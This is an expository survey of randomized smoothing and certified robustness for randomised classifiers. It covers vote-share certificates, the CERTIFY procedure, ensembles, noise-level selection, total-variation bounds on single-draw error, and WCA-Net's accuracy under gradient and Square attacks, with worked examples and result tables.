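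Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, offer a test with a strict error guarantee that holds whenever sampling stops and however many answers are possible. The user names a label before sampling. The test certifies it as the single most likely answer once a betting argument like Voráček's shows that it is more likely than the strongest rival seen so far, and its share is provably larger than any unseen answer's could be. With an allowed error of 5 per cent, an answer that has not appeared in 12 draws could still have a share of up to 35 per cent, so a label with a small share takes many draws to certify even if it is far ahead of every rival.

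On ER-REASON, a benchmark of emergency-room decisions, the language model Qwen3-30B repeated the same answer so often that the test certified at least 98 per cent of cases, after about 12 draws on average. In a simulated near tie, the test and the alternatives rarely certified anything within the allowed number of draws. To measure how often the test fails, Ota and colleagues also tried to certify the runner-up instead of the leader. The highest failure rate was 5.2 per cent, consistent with the 5 per cent limit after allowing for sampling error. The guarantee does not cover a user who names the leader only after looking at the votes.

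Liu and colleagues' method, BARS, limits the number of draws and can also refuse to answer. Its "certified" version has proven error bounds but needs more draws than users of language models normally take. Its "practical" version uses narrower margins without a proof. The language-model experiments use only the practical version, with Qwen2.5-7B and 16 stored answers per question. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it drew 22.3 per cent fewer answers than a fixed vote of eight, but it refused 18.8 per cent of the questions, and the early refusals account for part of the reduction. On the harder MATH benchmark, 82.5 per cent of the answers that passed its agreement check were correct, but it refused half of the difficult questions.

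Liu and colleagues also identify a problem with stopping rules that estimate the variance from the draws themselves. If the first two draws agree, the estimated variance is zero, and a rule that relies on this estimate alone stops immediately. In their simulations, such a rule wrongly certified a large lead in about 33 per cent of runs. A version with an extra term that is never zero did so in none of 200,000 runs.

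### Ensembles and the floor set by shared noise

More votes measure a vote share more precisely but do not change it. To raise the share itself, engineers must increase the mean gap or reduce its variance within a single draw, and one way to reduce the variance is to replace one network with an ensemble. Suppose that k networks all receive the same noisy input, each with gap variance s², and that any two of the gaps have correlation ρ. The variance of the average gap contains k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, all divided by k²:

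variance of the average gap = s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

As k grows, this falls towards ρs² but not below it. The networks receive the same noise, and noise that raises one network's score for "cat" tends to raise the others' scores too.

Horváth and colleagues split the variation between networks into two parts. One comes from training, since networks trained from different random starting points give different logits even on a clean image. The other comes from the noise added at run time. On CIFAR-10, they estimated that the correlation between networks was about zero for the training part and 0.82 for the noise part.

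With ρ = 0.82, averaging 50 networks reduces the noise variance by only 18 per cent. If m stays the same, the error probability for an input with m/s = 0.707 falls from 0.24 to 0.22. Averaging 50 independent draws of one network would bring it below one in a million, because the variance of an average of independent draws falls towards zero as draws are added.

Most of the benefit of an ensemble must therefore come from reducing the training part of the variance. Once a network is trained, this part is fixed and gives the network its own mean gap m. On a given image, m is small or negative for some networks. Averaging many networks moves m towards the average over all possible training runs. Horváth and colleagues add both variances in their model, so their error probabilities describe a network that has yet to be trained. If a trained network has an unusually large m on some image, replacing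 it with an ensemble could make the prediction on that image less reliable.

In their worked example, replacing one network with an ensemble of 50 raised the expected certified radius by 191 per cent, while taking 50 times as many noisy draws from one network raised it by 28 per cent. The table compares one network with an ensemble of ten on CIFAR-10 at a noise level of 0.5. The average certified radius counts wrong predictions as having a radius of zero.

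| Training method | Radius, one network | Radius, ten networks | Accuracy, one | Accuracy, ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.535 | 0.648 | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Rewarding agreement under noise | 0.708 | 0.756 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| Noisy images altered by an attack | 0.707 | 0.730 | 52.6 | 52.4 |

The radius grew by 21 per cent with the simplest training method and by 7 and 3 per cent with the other two. Ensembles helped least when training had already made single networks steadier under noise.

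Three to five networks gave most of the improvement, as the formula predicts. Using k networks removes a share 1 − 1/k of the variance that averaging can remove, or 80 per cent with five. Horváth and colleagues also reduce computation by running the networks one at a time and stopping if the first few agree. With ten networks, stopping when the first five agreed made certification 1.6 times as fast and left the average radius unchanged. Stopping when the first two agreed made it 3.25 times as fast and kept 81 per cent of the gain over a single network.

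### Smooth scores

The variance of a score also depends on how steeply the score changes with the input. If a smooth function h receives an input with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on each coordinate, the Gaussian Poincaré inequality says that

variance of h ≤ σ² × mean of ‖∇h‖²

where ‖∇h‖ is the length of the gradient, the rate at which h changes in its steepest direction. For a linear function the two sides are equal. The mean runs over the noisy inputs, so a function can be very steep in a few places and still have a low variance.

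Applying this to the gap gives an upper limit on s. If σ is 0.25 and the gradient of the gap is never longer than 2, then s is at most 0.5. A mean gap of 1.5 is then at least three standard deviations from zero, and Cantelli's inequality limits the probability of a wrong label to 10 per cent. Scaling down all the logits would reduce the gradient and the mean gap m by the same factor, so a network with a smaller gradient makes fewer errors only if it keeps its mean gap.

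Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, use the inequality to make the average of a smoothed classifier easier to estimate. The Lipschitz constant in the title is the largest rate at which a function can change. Their method has three steps:

1. Start with a network that has a small Lipschitz constant, so that noise changes its scores little.
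2. Convert the logits of each draw into scores between 0 and 1 that sum to one, using a rule such as softmax with an adjustable temperature, and average the scores over the noise.
3. Lower the leading class's average and raise the others' by an allowance for sampling error, and use the margin that remains to calculate a certified radius.

The conversion in the second step affects both the margin and the variance. A hard vote gives the winning class a score of 1 and all others 0, which produces a wide margin, but the scores jump whenever the label changes, and the Poincaré inequality does not apply to such jumps. A softer conversion varies less between draws but narrows the margin, so Delattre and colleagues choose one that balances the two.

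The allowance in the third step comes from the empirical Bernstein inequality, which uses the variance measured in the sample. Hoeffding's inequality ignores the measured variance and allows for the largest possible one. With 10,000 draws and α = 0.001, Hoeffding's allowance is 0.019. Bernstein's is 0.006 if the variance of the score is 0.01, but 0.021 if the variance is 0.25, the maximum. Bernstein's allowance includes a term that does not depend on the variance. This term shrinks in proportion to 1/n, faster than Hoeffding's allowance, but with 100 draws it is still about 0.18, while Hoeffding's entire allowance is 0.19. Bernstein's inequality therefore offers almost no advantage with so few draws, even for scores that vary very little.

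Delattre and colleagues report higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including for existing networks they did not retrain. They warn that forcing the Lipschitz constant to be small everywhere can make a network less accurate. They note that training on noisy images lowers the constant more gently.

Changing the conversion, like rescaling the logits as described earlier, can alter which class has the highest average but not the label of any draw. It cannot make single draws more reliable, and helps only by reducing the number of draws needed to establish an average.

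## What a robustness certificate promises about a borderline input

The certificate of Cohen and colleagues covers the classifier's majority vote, and its radius grows with the winning class's lead. A borderline input has a small lead, so the certificate gives its majority vote little protection, and a single random prediction has even less.

### The smoothing theorem

Suppose we add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value of an image. Let p_A be the vote share of the winning class and p_B the share of the runner-up. We measure a perturbation by its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The theorem says that the vote stays the same under every perturbation shorter than

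R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. With two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). Pixel values run from 0 to 1, usually in 255 steps. A perturbation of length 1 could change one value from 0 to 1, or change 1,000 values by about 8 steps each.

For a two-class linear classifier, noise on the input makes the gap Gaussian, so Φ⁻¹(p_A) equals m/s when m is positive. The radius is then σ · m/s, which equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, Φ⁻¹(p_A) plays the same role as m/s, so a borderline input gets a small radius.

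The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier, which may itself be random. A network with dropout qualifies if we also add Gaussian noise to the input and measure the vote share over both kinds of randomness. Noise in the weights or activations alone does not give a certificate under this theorem.

The noisy copies of an image form a Gaussian cloud centred on it, and a perturbation of length d moves the whole cloud by d. We know only that the base classifier assigns class A to a region containing a share p_A of the original cloud. The proof finds the worst base classifier consistent with this, which is the one whose region contains the smallest share of the moved cloud.

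By an argument from hypothesis testing called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst region is the one where the moved cloud is thinnest relative to the original. For two Gaussian clouds of equal spread, the ratio of their densities depends only on the position along the direction of movement. The worst region therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, as a linear classifier would produce. The boundary starts at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the centre of the cloud, and the perturbation moves the centre d closer to it. The vote share of class A is therefore at least

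Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ)

By the same argument, the runner-up's share can rise to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + d/σ). Class A keeps its lead as long as the lower bound on its share is larger than this upper bound, which holds when d is less than R.

If we know only p_A and p_B, we cannot certify a radius larger than R, because the worst-case classifier has these vote shares and changes its vote just beyond R. But a real classifier can be far more robust than its certificate, so a small radius does not prove that an input is easy to attack. Cohen and colleagues give an example with one input coordinate. Suppose σ = 1 and the classifier returns class B between −0.6 and 0.6 and class A everywhere else. At zero, class A has a vote share of 0.55, so the radius is only 0.12. Yet moving the input in either direction shifts the noise away from the B region, so no perturbation changes the vote.

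### What remains for a single draw

The vote returns class A as long as A stays ahead, but the user of a single draw cares how often A appears. The formula for the guaranteed vote share covers both. In a two-class example, σ is 0.5 and the correct class has a vote share of 0.9.

| Size of the perturbation | Guaranteed vote share | Largest chance that one draw is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 10% |
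| 0.10 | 0.86 | 14% |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.50 | 0.61 | 39% |
| 0.64 | 0.50 | 50% |

The certified radius is 0.64, so a perturbation of size 0.5 cannot change the vote, but it may make 39 per cent of single draws wrong.

To keep each draw correct with probability at least q, we set the guaranteed vote share equal to q and solve for the size of the perturbation:

radius for single draws = σ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(q))

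For q = 0.8, each draw stays at least 80 per cent reliable against attacks up to size 0.22, about a third of the radius for the vote. No radius exists for q above 0.9, because single draws are wrong 10 per cent of the time even without an attack. Protecting the vote against attacks up to size 0.5 requires a vote share of 0.84 on the original image, whereas keeping each draw 95 per cent reliable up to that size requires 0.996.

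An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can also push the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT usually abstains. To prevent this, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a radius within which the winner keeps a set minimum lead. With two classes, the formula for single draws gives such a radius, and q = 0.8 is enough to prevent frequent abstention when PREDICT uses 100 draws.

### How CERTIFY works

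To estimate p_A and the radius, Cohen and colleagues use a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Run the base classifier on a few noisy copies of the input, usually 100, and take the most common label as a guess at the winner.
2. Run it on many fresh noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often this label appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound on the label's true vote share, using an exact binomial method (Clopper–Pearson) that overstates the share with probability at most α.
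4. If the lower bound exceeds one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

The second step uses fresh copies because the label that leads in a small sample often leads partly by luck, so reusing the same copies would overstate its share.

With α = 0.001 and 100,000 draws, a label needs an observed share of about 50.5 per cent to receive a certificate. With 10,000 draws it needs 51.5 per cent, and with 100 draws 66 per cent. An input that barely passes gets a very small certified radius. For example, with 100,000 draws, an observed share of 51 per cent and σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.003, which is smaller than a change of 1/255 in a single pixel value.

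Even if all 100,000 draws agree, the lower bound is only α^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet photograph on 2019 hardware.

The CIFAR-10 results show how common weak majorities are. A certified radius of at least σ requires a vote share of about 0.84, so the accuracy at radius zero minus the certified accuracy at radius σ gives the fraction of inputs whose majority vote is correct but falls below that share.

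| Noise σ | Correct votes, any radius | Correct votes, radius at least σ | Part of correct votes with a share below 0.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 21% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 43% | 35% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 22% | 53% |

Without any attack, single draws at the highest noise level are wrong about 16 per cent of the time or more for over half of the images that the vote labels correctly.

### Inputs that lead without a majority

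CERTIFY assumes the worst case, in which one rival receives all the other votes (p_B = 1 − p_A), rather than estimating the runner-up's share. Cohen and colleagues justify this by observing that the remaining votes usually go to a single runner-up. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) notes that this shortcut tests whether a class keeps a majority, although the class only needs to keep more votes than any rival.

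Suppose the winner has 45 per cent of the votes and no rival has more than 10 per cent. CERTIFY abstains because 45 per cent is below one half, but the full theorem gives a radius of 0.58σ. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) describes a variant that could certify this input. It abstains if it finds no clear winner, and otherwise tests for a clear runner-up. If it finds one, it bounds the two shares separately on 100,000 fresh draws, with a stricter error allowance for each bound. If it doesn't, it uses Cohen's shortcut. Splitting α equally between the two bounds would give a radius of about 0.56σ here, only slightly smaller than the theorem's 0.58σ.

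The shortcut has an advantage for users of single draws, because each valid certificate from CERTIFY implies that a draw anywhere inside the radius returns the certified label more than half the time. A certificate from the full theorem does not guarantee this. In the example, 55 per cent of draws already disagree with the vote on the original input, and the winning label's share could be as low as 24 per cent at the edge of the radius.

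### What α means across a test set

The allowance α applies to one run of CERTIFY on one input. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so α = 0.001 allows up to ten false certificates on average, and nobody would know which they were. If every image carried the full 0.1 per cent risk, at least one false certificate would be almost certain.

Cohen and colleagues show how to allow for this in the reported accuracy. Let a be the share of m test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and at least the stated radius. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the true share is at least

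(1/(1 − α)) · [a − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/ρ)/m) − ln(1/ρ)/(3m)]

For a = 61 per cent, m = 10,000 and α = ρ = 0.001, this gives 60.8 per cent. The correction to the overall accuracy is tiny, but it does not identify the faulty certificates.

CERTIFY has a realistic chance of certifying the wrong class only very close to a tie. It must first guess the wrong class and then find an apparent majority for it. If that class has a true share of 49.9 per cent, the second step succeeds about once in 10,000 runs, and at 49.5 per cent less than once in a billion. Rerunning CERTIFY until it returns a certificate removes this protection. On an exact tie, 1,000 runs would probably produce at least one certificate.

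### Which averages a certificate can cover

The theorem extends from votes to any average of scores between 0 and 1. Cohen and colleagues credit two later papers from 2019 with this general result. If h̄ is the mean score under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the input, a perturbation of length d changes Φ⁻¹(h̄) by at most d/σ. The theorem for votes is the special case where the score is 1 when the label is A and 0 otherwise. Using softmax probabilities as the scores gives a certificate for the mean-probability prediction, with mean probabilities in place of vote shares.

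One input can therefore have two valid certificates for different labels. In the earlier example, the gap is +5 in 40 per cent of draws and −1 in the rest. If Gaussian noise on the input produced these gaps, the majority vote would choose the wrong class with a certified radius of 0.25σ, while the mean probability would favour the correct class with a radius of 0.15σ. Within 0.15σ of the input, neither prediction could change, so the two would still disagree.

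Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a class's mean score as well as the predicted label. Their method gives a radius around the input within which the mean score, or its lead over another class's, stays above a chosen threshold. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution of scores across draws gave a significantly larger radius than using the mean alone.

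Logits have no upper or lower limit, so their mean gets no certificate without further assumptions. Suppose an input has a single coordinate and σ = 1. The gap is +1 everywhere except more than 4 units to the right of the input, where it is −10,000. Noise reaches that region in about 3 draws out of 100,000, so the mean gap is +0.68 and the vote has a certified radius of 4. A perturbation of 0.5 to the right makes the extreme values about seven times as common, and the mean gap falls to −1.33. We can make the perturbation needed to change the sign of the mean gap as small as we like by moving the region further away and making its values more extreme.

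One remedy is to limit the range of the gap. If the gap always lies between −10 and +10, we can rescale it to a score between 0 and 1, and a mean gap of 2 becomes a mean score of 0.6. The mean-logit prediction then has a radius of 0.25σ. With a range of ±100, the same mean gap gives a radius of only 0.025σ. The other remedy is to limit how steeply the gap changes with the input. If the gap never changes faster than L per unit of distance, a mean gap of m stays positive for perturbations up to m/L.

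### Choosing the noise for each input

For a given vote share, a larger σ increases the certificate's radius. But more noise also makes the image harder to recognise, which usually lowers the vote share. An image that falls short of a majority at σ = 1 may have a large one at σ = 0.25.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, choose the noise level separately for each image. One smoothed classifier votes on the noise level, and a second uses that level to label the image. The chosen level must not change under an attack, so both votes need a certificate. If the noise level is certified up to R_σ and the label up to R_c, the final radius is the smaller of the two. Each certificate is allowed a failure probability of α/2, so the total is at most α.

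The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images with a correct label and a certificate of at least the stated radius. All results use 10,000 draws and α = 0.001. Multiscale is an earlier method that also varies the noise.

| Method | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 4.9 |
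| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, with extra training | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 5.3 |
| Dual, with extra training | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 6.7 |

At each radius in the table, some fixed noise level does better than the dual method with the same classifier, though Sun and colleagues emphasise that a single system now works at both small and large radii. Even after extra training, the dual method does worse than a fixed σ of 0.5 at radii up to 1.25. It does better than Multiscale at most radii, but at a radius of 2 on ImageNet it certifies 17.0 per cent of images, against 25.2 per cent for Multiscale. The dual method took 22.6 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

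For a borderline input, the method can help if a different noise level gives the correct class a clear majority. It still uses CERTIFY for the label, so a class with 45 per cent of the votes at the chosen level gets no certificate. The first stage also creates a new kind of borderline input, one for which the vote on the noise level is nearly tied. R_σ is then close to zero or does not exist, and the final certificate is just as weak, no matter how stable the label is.

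### Predicting the vote share without sampling

*RRISE* avoids sampling for each new input. It first measures the vote shares of the training images, using up to 10,000 noisy copies of each, and trains a second network to predict these shares from the clean image in one pass. On a separate calibration set, it then measures how far the network's prediction for the leading class exceeds the lower bound found by sampling. A high percentile of these differences becomes a fixed safety margin, δ. If the predicted share for a new image is q_A, its certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ), provided q_A − δ exceeds one half.

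Across four data sets, the share of images that the method labelled correctly and certified was 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points lower than with ordinary sampling. The paper also reports results for the weakest cases that still get a certificate, which are images whose lower bound on the vote share lies between 0.5 and 0.75.

| Data set | Weak cases, sampling | Correct among them | Weak cases, RRISE | Correct among them |
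|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 4.8% | 45% | 4.7% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10 | 17.0% | 42% | 16.1% | 44% |
| CIFAR-100 | 19.7% | 15% | 24.2% | 21% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 20.8% | 15% | 22.9% | 15% |

Most of these certificates are for a wrong label, whichever method produces them. On CIFAR-10, ordinary sampling gave a correct, certified label for 70.9 per cent of all images, but for only 42 per cent of the weak cases. When the certified radius is small, the vote may therefore be wrong.

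The guarantees in this comparison are much weaker than Cohen's, because both methods used a failure allowance of 25 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent. For *RRISE*, the allowance is also an average over inputs, whereas CERTIFY's applies to each input separately. The weak cases make up 16 per cent of CIFAR-10, so the guarantee would still hold even if the predicted share were too high on all of them. A stricter allowance increases δ, which can leave borderline inputs without a certificate. The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same population as the calibration set.

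Building the second network takes a large amount of computation at the start. The total computation falls below that of taking 10,000 draws per image after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images. For methods that stop sampling early, the paper reports that this point comes after 165,000 to 425,000 images, but its own formula and computation figures imply about 67,000 to 180,000.

### Does a certificate make a system secure?

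Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* that users are likely to read too much into certificates. Cullen and colleagues point out that the certified radius is only a lower limit on the distance to the nearest input with a different label, though researchers often describe it as a lower limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The certified label may be wrong, and the input may already be the product of an attack.

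One example is a random classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed class with probability 0.75. Every input gets a certificate with a radius of 0.67σ, although the classifier has learned nothing. A quarter of its single draws still disagree with the certified class.

Cullen and colleagues are right that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has attacked an input, but it can show that an attack did not change the label. Suppose an attacker can change an image by at most 0.3, and we receive an image with a certified radius of 0.5. The original image lies within 0.3 of the one we received, so the vote gives both the same label. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker's limit is known and lies within the radius. For a borderline input, the radius is usually smaller than any realistic limit, so the certificate cannot rule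 out that an attack changed the label.

Critics also object that attackers need not limit themselves to changes that are small by the chosen measure of distance. Rotating an image slightly, or changing many pixels by a very small amount, can produce a large Euclidean change that a person would hardly notice. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and changing each by one step out of 255 gives a perturbation of length 1.5. That is three times the radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified only 49 per cent of ImageNet photographs.

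Publishing certificates can help an attacker, according to Cullen and colleagues, because the radius shows where no adversarial example exists and so narrows the search. They recommend showing a model's certificates only to people with trusted access to it. They also ask researchers to compare the drawbacks of different methods more carefully, test on data closer to real use and develop secure, openly audited code.

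Cullen and colleagues consider two replies. The first is that partial protection is better than none. They accept this but expect that calling the result a guarantee will make users complacent about other defences, turning certification into "security theater". The second is that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, so researchers are not responsible for public misunderstanding. Cullen and colleagues answer that people without technical training will make decisions based on these claims, so researchers should state the limits clearly. Both answers rest on predictions about how people will behave, and the paper offers no direct evidence that users of certified systems have become complacent. Its point about wrong labels does not depend on such predictions, and the results for weak cases in the *RRISE* experiments support it even without an attacker.

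## How far an attack can raise the error rate of a single draw

Someone who runs a randomised classifier only once needs to know how likely that run is to give a wrong label under attack. A certificate for the majority vote is of little help here, because with two classes almost half of all draws can be wrong without changing the vote. Some theorems instead bound how far an attack can shift the distribution from which the label is drawn.

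### Moving the label distribution

Pinot and colleagues define the risk of a randomised classifier as the Gibbs risk, the probability that one draw on a random input returns a wrong label. The adversarial risk is the same probability after an attacker has moved each input by a distance of at most α to make a wrong label as likely as possible.

The theorem measures the shift in the label distribution by total variation distance. For two distributions P and Q over the labels, this is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of labels:

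TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets of labels A

Suppose that draws on a photograph return "cat" 70 per cent of the time, "dog" 20 per cent and "fox" 10 per cent, and that an attack changes these shares to 50, 35 and 15 per cent. The probability of "cat" falls by 20 percentage points, and no other set of labels changes in probability by more, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.2.

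Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretical evidence for adversarial robustness through randomization*, give an equivalent definition. If we draw one label from each distribution and let the draws depend on each other in any way, the distance is the smallest possible probability that the labels differ. For a deterministic classifier, it is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes.

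The theorem in the 2021 paper is that if no perturbation of size α or less moves the label distribution by more than ε in total variation, then

adversarial risk − risk ≤ ε

An attack can change the probability of any set of classes by at most ε. All the classes except the correct one form such a set, so the attack can raise the chance of an error by at most ε. This holds for every input, so it also holds for the average over inputs. In the example, if the animal is a cat, the chance of an error rises from 30 to 50 per cent, which is the maximum increase of 0.2.

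To use the theorem we need a value for ε. If the classifier adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every coordinate of its input, Pinot and colleagues show that we can take

ε = 2Φ(α/2σ) − 1

The noisy copies of the original input and of the attacked input form two Gaussian clouds whose centres are at most α apart. The set that best separates them is everything on one side of the plane halfway between the centres. It contains a share Φ(α/2σ) of one cloud and 1 − Φ(α/2σ) of the other, a difference of ε. The rest of the network only processes the noisy input, and processing cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

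| Perturbation size α/σ | Largest rise in error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 38 |
| 2 | 68 |

The 2019 paper derives a limit of this kind by bounding the Rényi divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, and converting the result into total variation. At α = σ, this gives 49 points instead of 38. But the 2019 result covers many other kinds of noise, added at any layer. For noise inside the network, α becomes the largest change that the perturbation can cause in that layer's activations, which is often hard to calculate for a deep network.

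The limit of 38 points at α = σ applies to the worst possible input. If we know an input's error probability e without an attack, the smoothing formula for vote shares gives a tighter limit of Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) + α/σ) on its error under attack. At α = σ, an error of 0.1 per cent can rise only to 1.8 per cent. The full 38-point increase is possible only for a borderline input, whose error can rise from 31 to 69 per cent.

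We can also use the tighter formula for a whole data set. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* proves that such limits are concave functions of e. For a concave function, the average of its values is at most its value at the average, so we can replace e with the risk of the classifier. With a risk of 5 per cent and α = σ, this gives an adversarial risk of at most 26 per cent, whereas adding 38 points to the risk gives a limit of 43 per cent.

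Pinot and colleagues report that their networks were more than 82 per cent accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with a guaranteed accuracy of 45 per cent against Euclidean perturbations of size 0.5. The guarantee is an average over images, so it does not show which images are safe.

Neither a small ε nor a certificate is evidence that a classifier is accurate. For example, a classifier that chooses between two classes by coin toss has an ε of zero and a risk of one half.

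### Noise near the end of the network

WCA-Net adds its noise to the activations just before the final layer, so the two-class score described earlier is exactly Gaussian. Eustratiadis and colleagues use this to bound the effect of an attack. If the score is signed so that it is positive when the label is correct, and has mean m and standard deviation s, the probability of a wrong label without an attack is Φ(−m/s).

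Now suppose that an attack can move the noise-free score by at most Δ. The noise enters after all the layers that the attack affects, so s stays the same, and the probability of a wrong label is at most Φ((Δ − m)/s). The function Φ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. Increasing its argument by Δ/s therefore increases its value by at most 0.4 times as much:

rise in the probability of a wrong label ≤ Δ/(√(2π) · s)

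The formula above is closely related to the total variation theorem. Two Gaussian scores with the same s and means Δ apart have a total variation distance of 2Φ(Δ/2s) − 1, and the formula is the tangent to this curve at Δ = 0. The two limits nearly agree when Δ is small compared with s. At Δ = s, the total variation limit is 0.38 and the tangent gives 0.40. At Δ = 4s, the total variation limit is 0.95, but the tangent gives 1.60, which is no use as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

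Eustratiadis and colleagues checked the formula on linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, with each image reduced to 32 numbers. For a linear classifier, Δ is the most an attacker can change each input multiplied by the sum of the absolute weights. The experiment used a gradient attack, which finds the most damaging perturbation of a linear classifier, so it tested the worst case. The measured accuracy never fell below the limit, and the limit remained informative for perturbations small enough to go unnoticed.

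For a deep network Δ is rarely known, so the theorem serves as a guide to training instead. Since a larger s makes the right-hand side smaller, the method adds a reward for noise variance to the usual training objective. The reward is the sum of ln(w_iᵀΣw_i) over the classes, where w_i holds the final-layer weights for class i and Σ is the covariance of the noise. Scaling up the weights would also increase this reward, but it multiplies Δ and s by the same factor and so doesn't make the right-hand side smaller. The method therefore also penalises large weights.

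The theorem covers two classes, and its extension to ten is informal. The reward measures the noise in each class's logit separately, so noise that raises two classes' logits together increases the reward without making the gap between them noisier.

### When more noise helps

Suppose the mean score is 1 and we change only the noise. The table gives the probability of a wrong label without an attack and under attacks that lower the score by 0.5, 1 or 2.

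| Noise s | No attack | Δ = 0.5 | Δ = 1 | Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.00003 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.99997 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

For Δ = 1, the attacked classifier is wrong half the time whether s is 0.25 or 2. Increasing s from 0.25 to 2 cuts the rise in error from 0.50 to 0.19 only because it increases the error without an attack from almost zero to 0.31.

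For Δ = 2, the extra noise does reduce the error rate under attack, from near 1 to 0.69. A single draw is still wrong more often than right, and the extra noise raises the error rate on unattacked inputs by the same amount as before.

For Δ = 0.5, more noise raises the error under attack from 0.02 to 0.40, and the increase caused by the attack from 0.02 to 0.09. Over the same range of noise, the theorem's limit on that increase falls from 0.80 to 0.10. A training method that lowers the limit therefore does not necessarily lower the increase itself.

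At a fixed mean, noise moves every error probability towards one half. This lowers the error probability only on inputs where the attack would have fooled the noise-free classifier. An attacked draw is reliable only if the mean left after the attack, m − Δ, is several times s.

This does not refute WCA-Net, because training can change m and Δ as well as s. The network's accuracy on ordinary images suggests that m/s stayed large on most of them, but only experiments can show whether (m − Δ)/s also stayed large.

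### WCA-Net under attack

The main attack in the experiments is projected gradient descent (PGD). It changes the image in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, and keeps every pixel value within a set distance of the original. On CIFAR-10 that distance was 8/255 and the attack took ten steps. A gradient from a single draw is partly noise, so Eustratiadis and colleagues averaged the gradients of 50 draws at each step. They found that using more than about 40 draws did not make the attack stronger.

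The table gives accuracy in per cent for several versions of the same network.

| Version | Ordinary images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93.3 | 3.9 |
| Noise added after the weights were trained | 93.1 | 41.6 |
| Noise independent across activations | 93.1 | 55.9 |
| WCA-Net, one draw | 93.2 | 71.4 |
| WCA-Net, logits of ten draws averaged | 93.2 | 68.8 |
| WCA-Net, attacker uses one gradient per step | 93.2 | 75.1 |

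The network does best when it learns the noise and the weights together and the noise can be correlated across activations. Training on attacked images, a common but computationally intensive defence, gave no further benefit. It lowered accuracy on ordinary images to 88.1 per cent and left accuracy under PGD at 70.4 per cent.

Averaging ten draws lowered accuracy under attack by 2.6 points. Against a simpler attack that takes one large step, the drop was 7.3 points, from 77.6 to 70.3 per cent. Eustratiadis and colleagues expected a drop, because averaging removes much of the noise the defence relies on. Averaging hurts when the mean is negative, so a net drop suggests that, among the attacked images close enough to a tie for noise to matter, more had a negative mean than a positive one.

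Gradient attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is. If the gradient is too noisy or misleading, PGD fails even though a damaging perturbation exists nearby. One check is to use an attack that needs no gradients, such as the Square attack, which randomly changes square patches of the image and keeps or rejects each change based only on the classifier's outputs. Eustratiadis and colleagues compared the Square attack with a stronger form of PGD that restarts from 100 random points. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

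| Largest pixel change, out of 255 | PGD, no noise | Square, no noise | PGD, WCA-Net | Square, WCA-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 32.9 | 73.2 | 51.7 |
| 8 | 0 | 6.0 | 71.2 | 49.0 |
| 32 | 0 | 0 | 56.4 | 44.3 |
| 128 | 0 | 0 | 10.5 | 28.6 |

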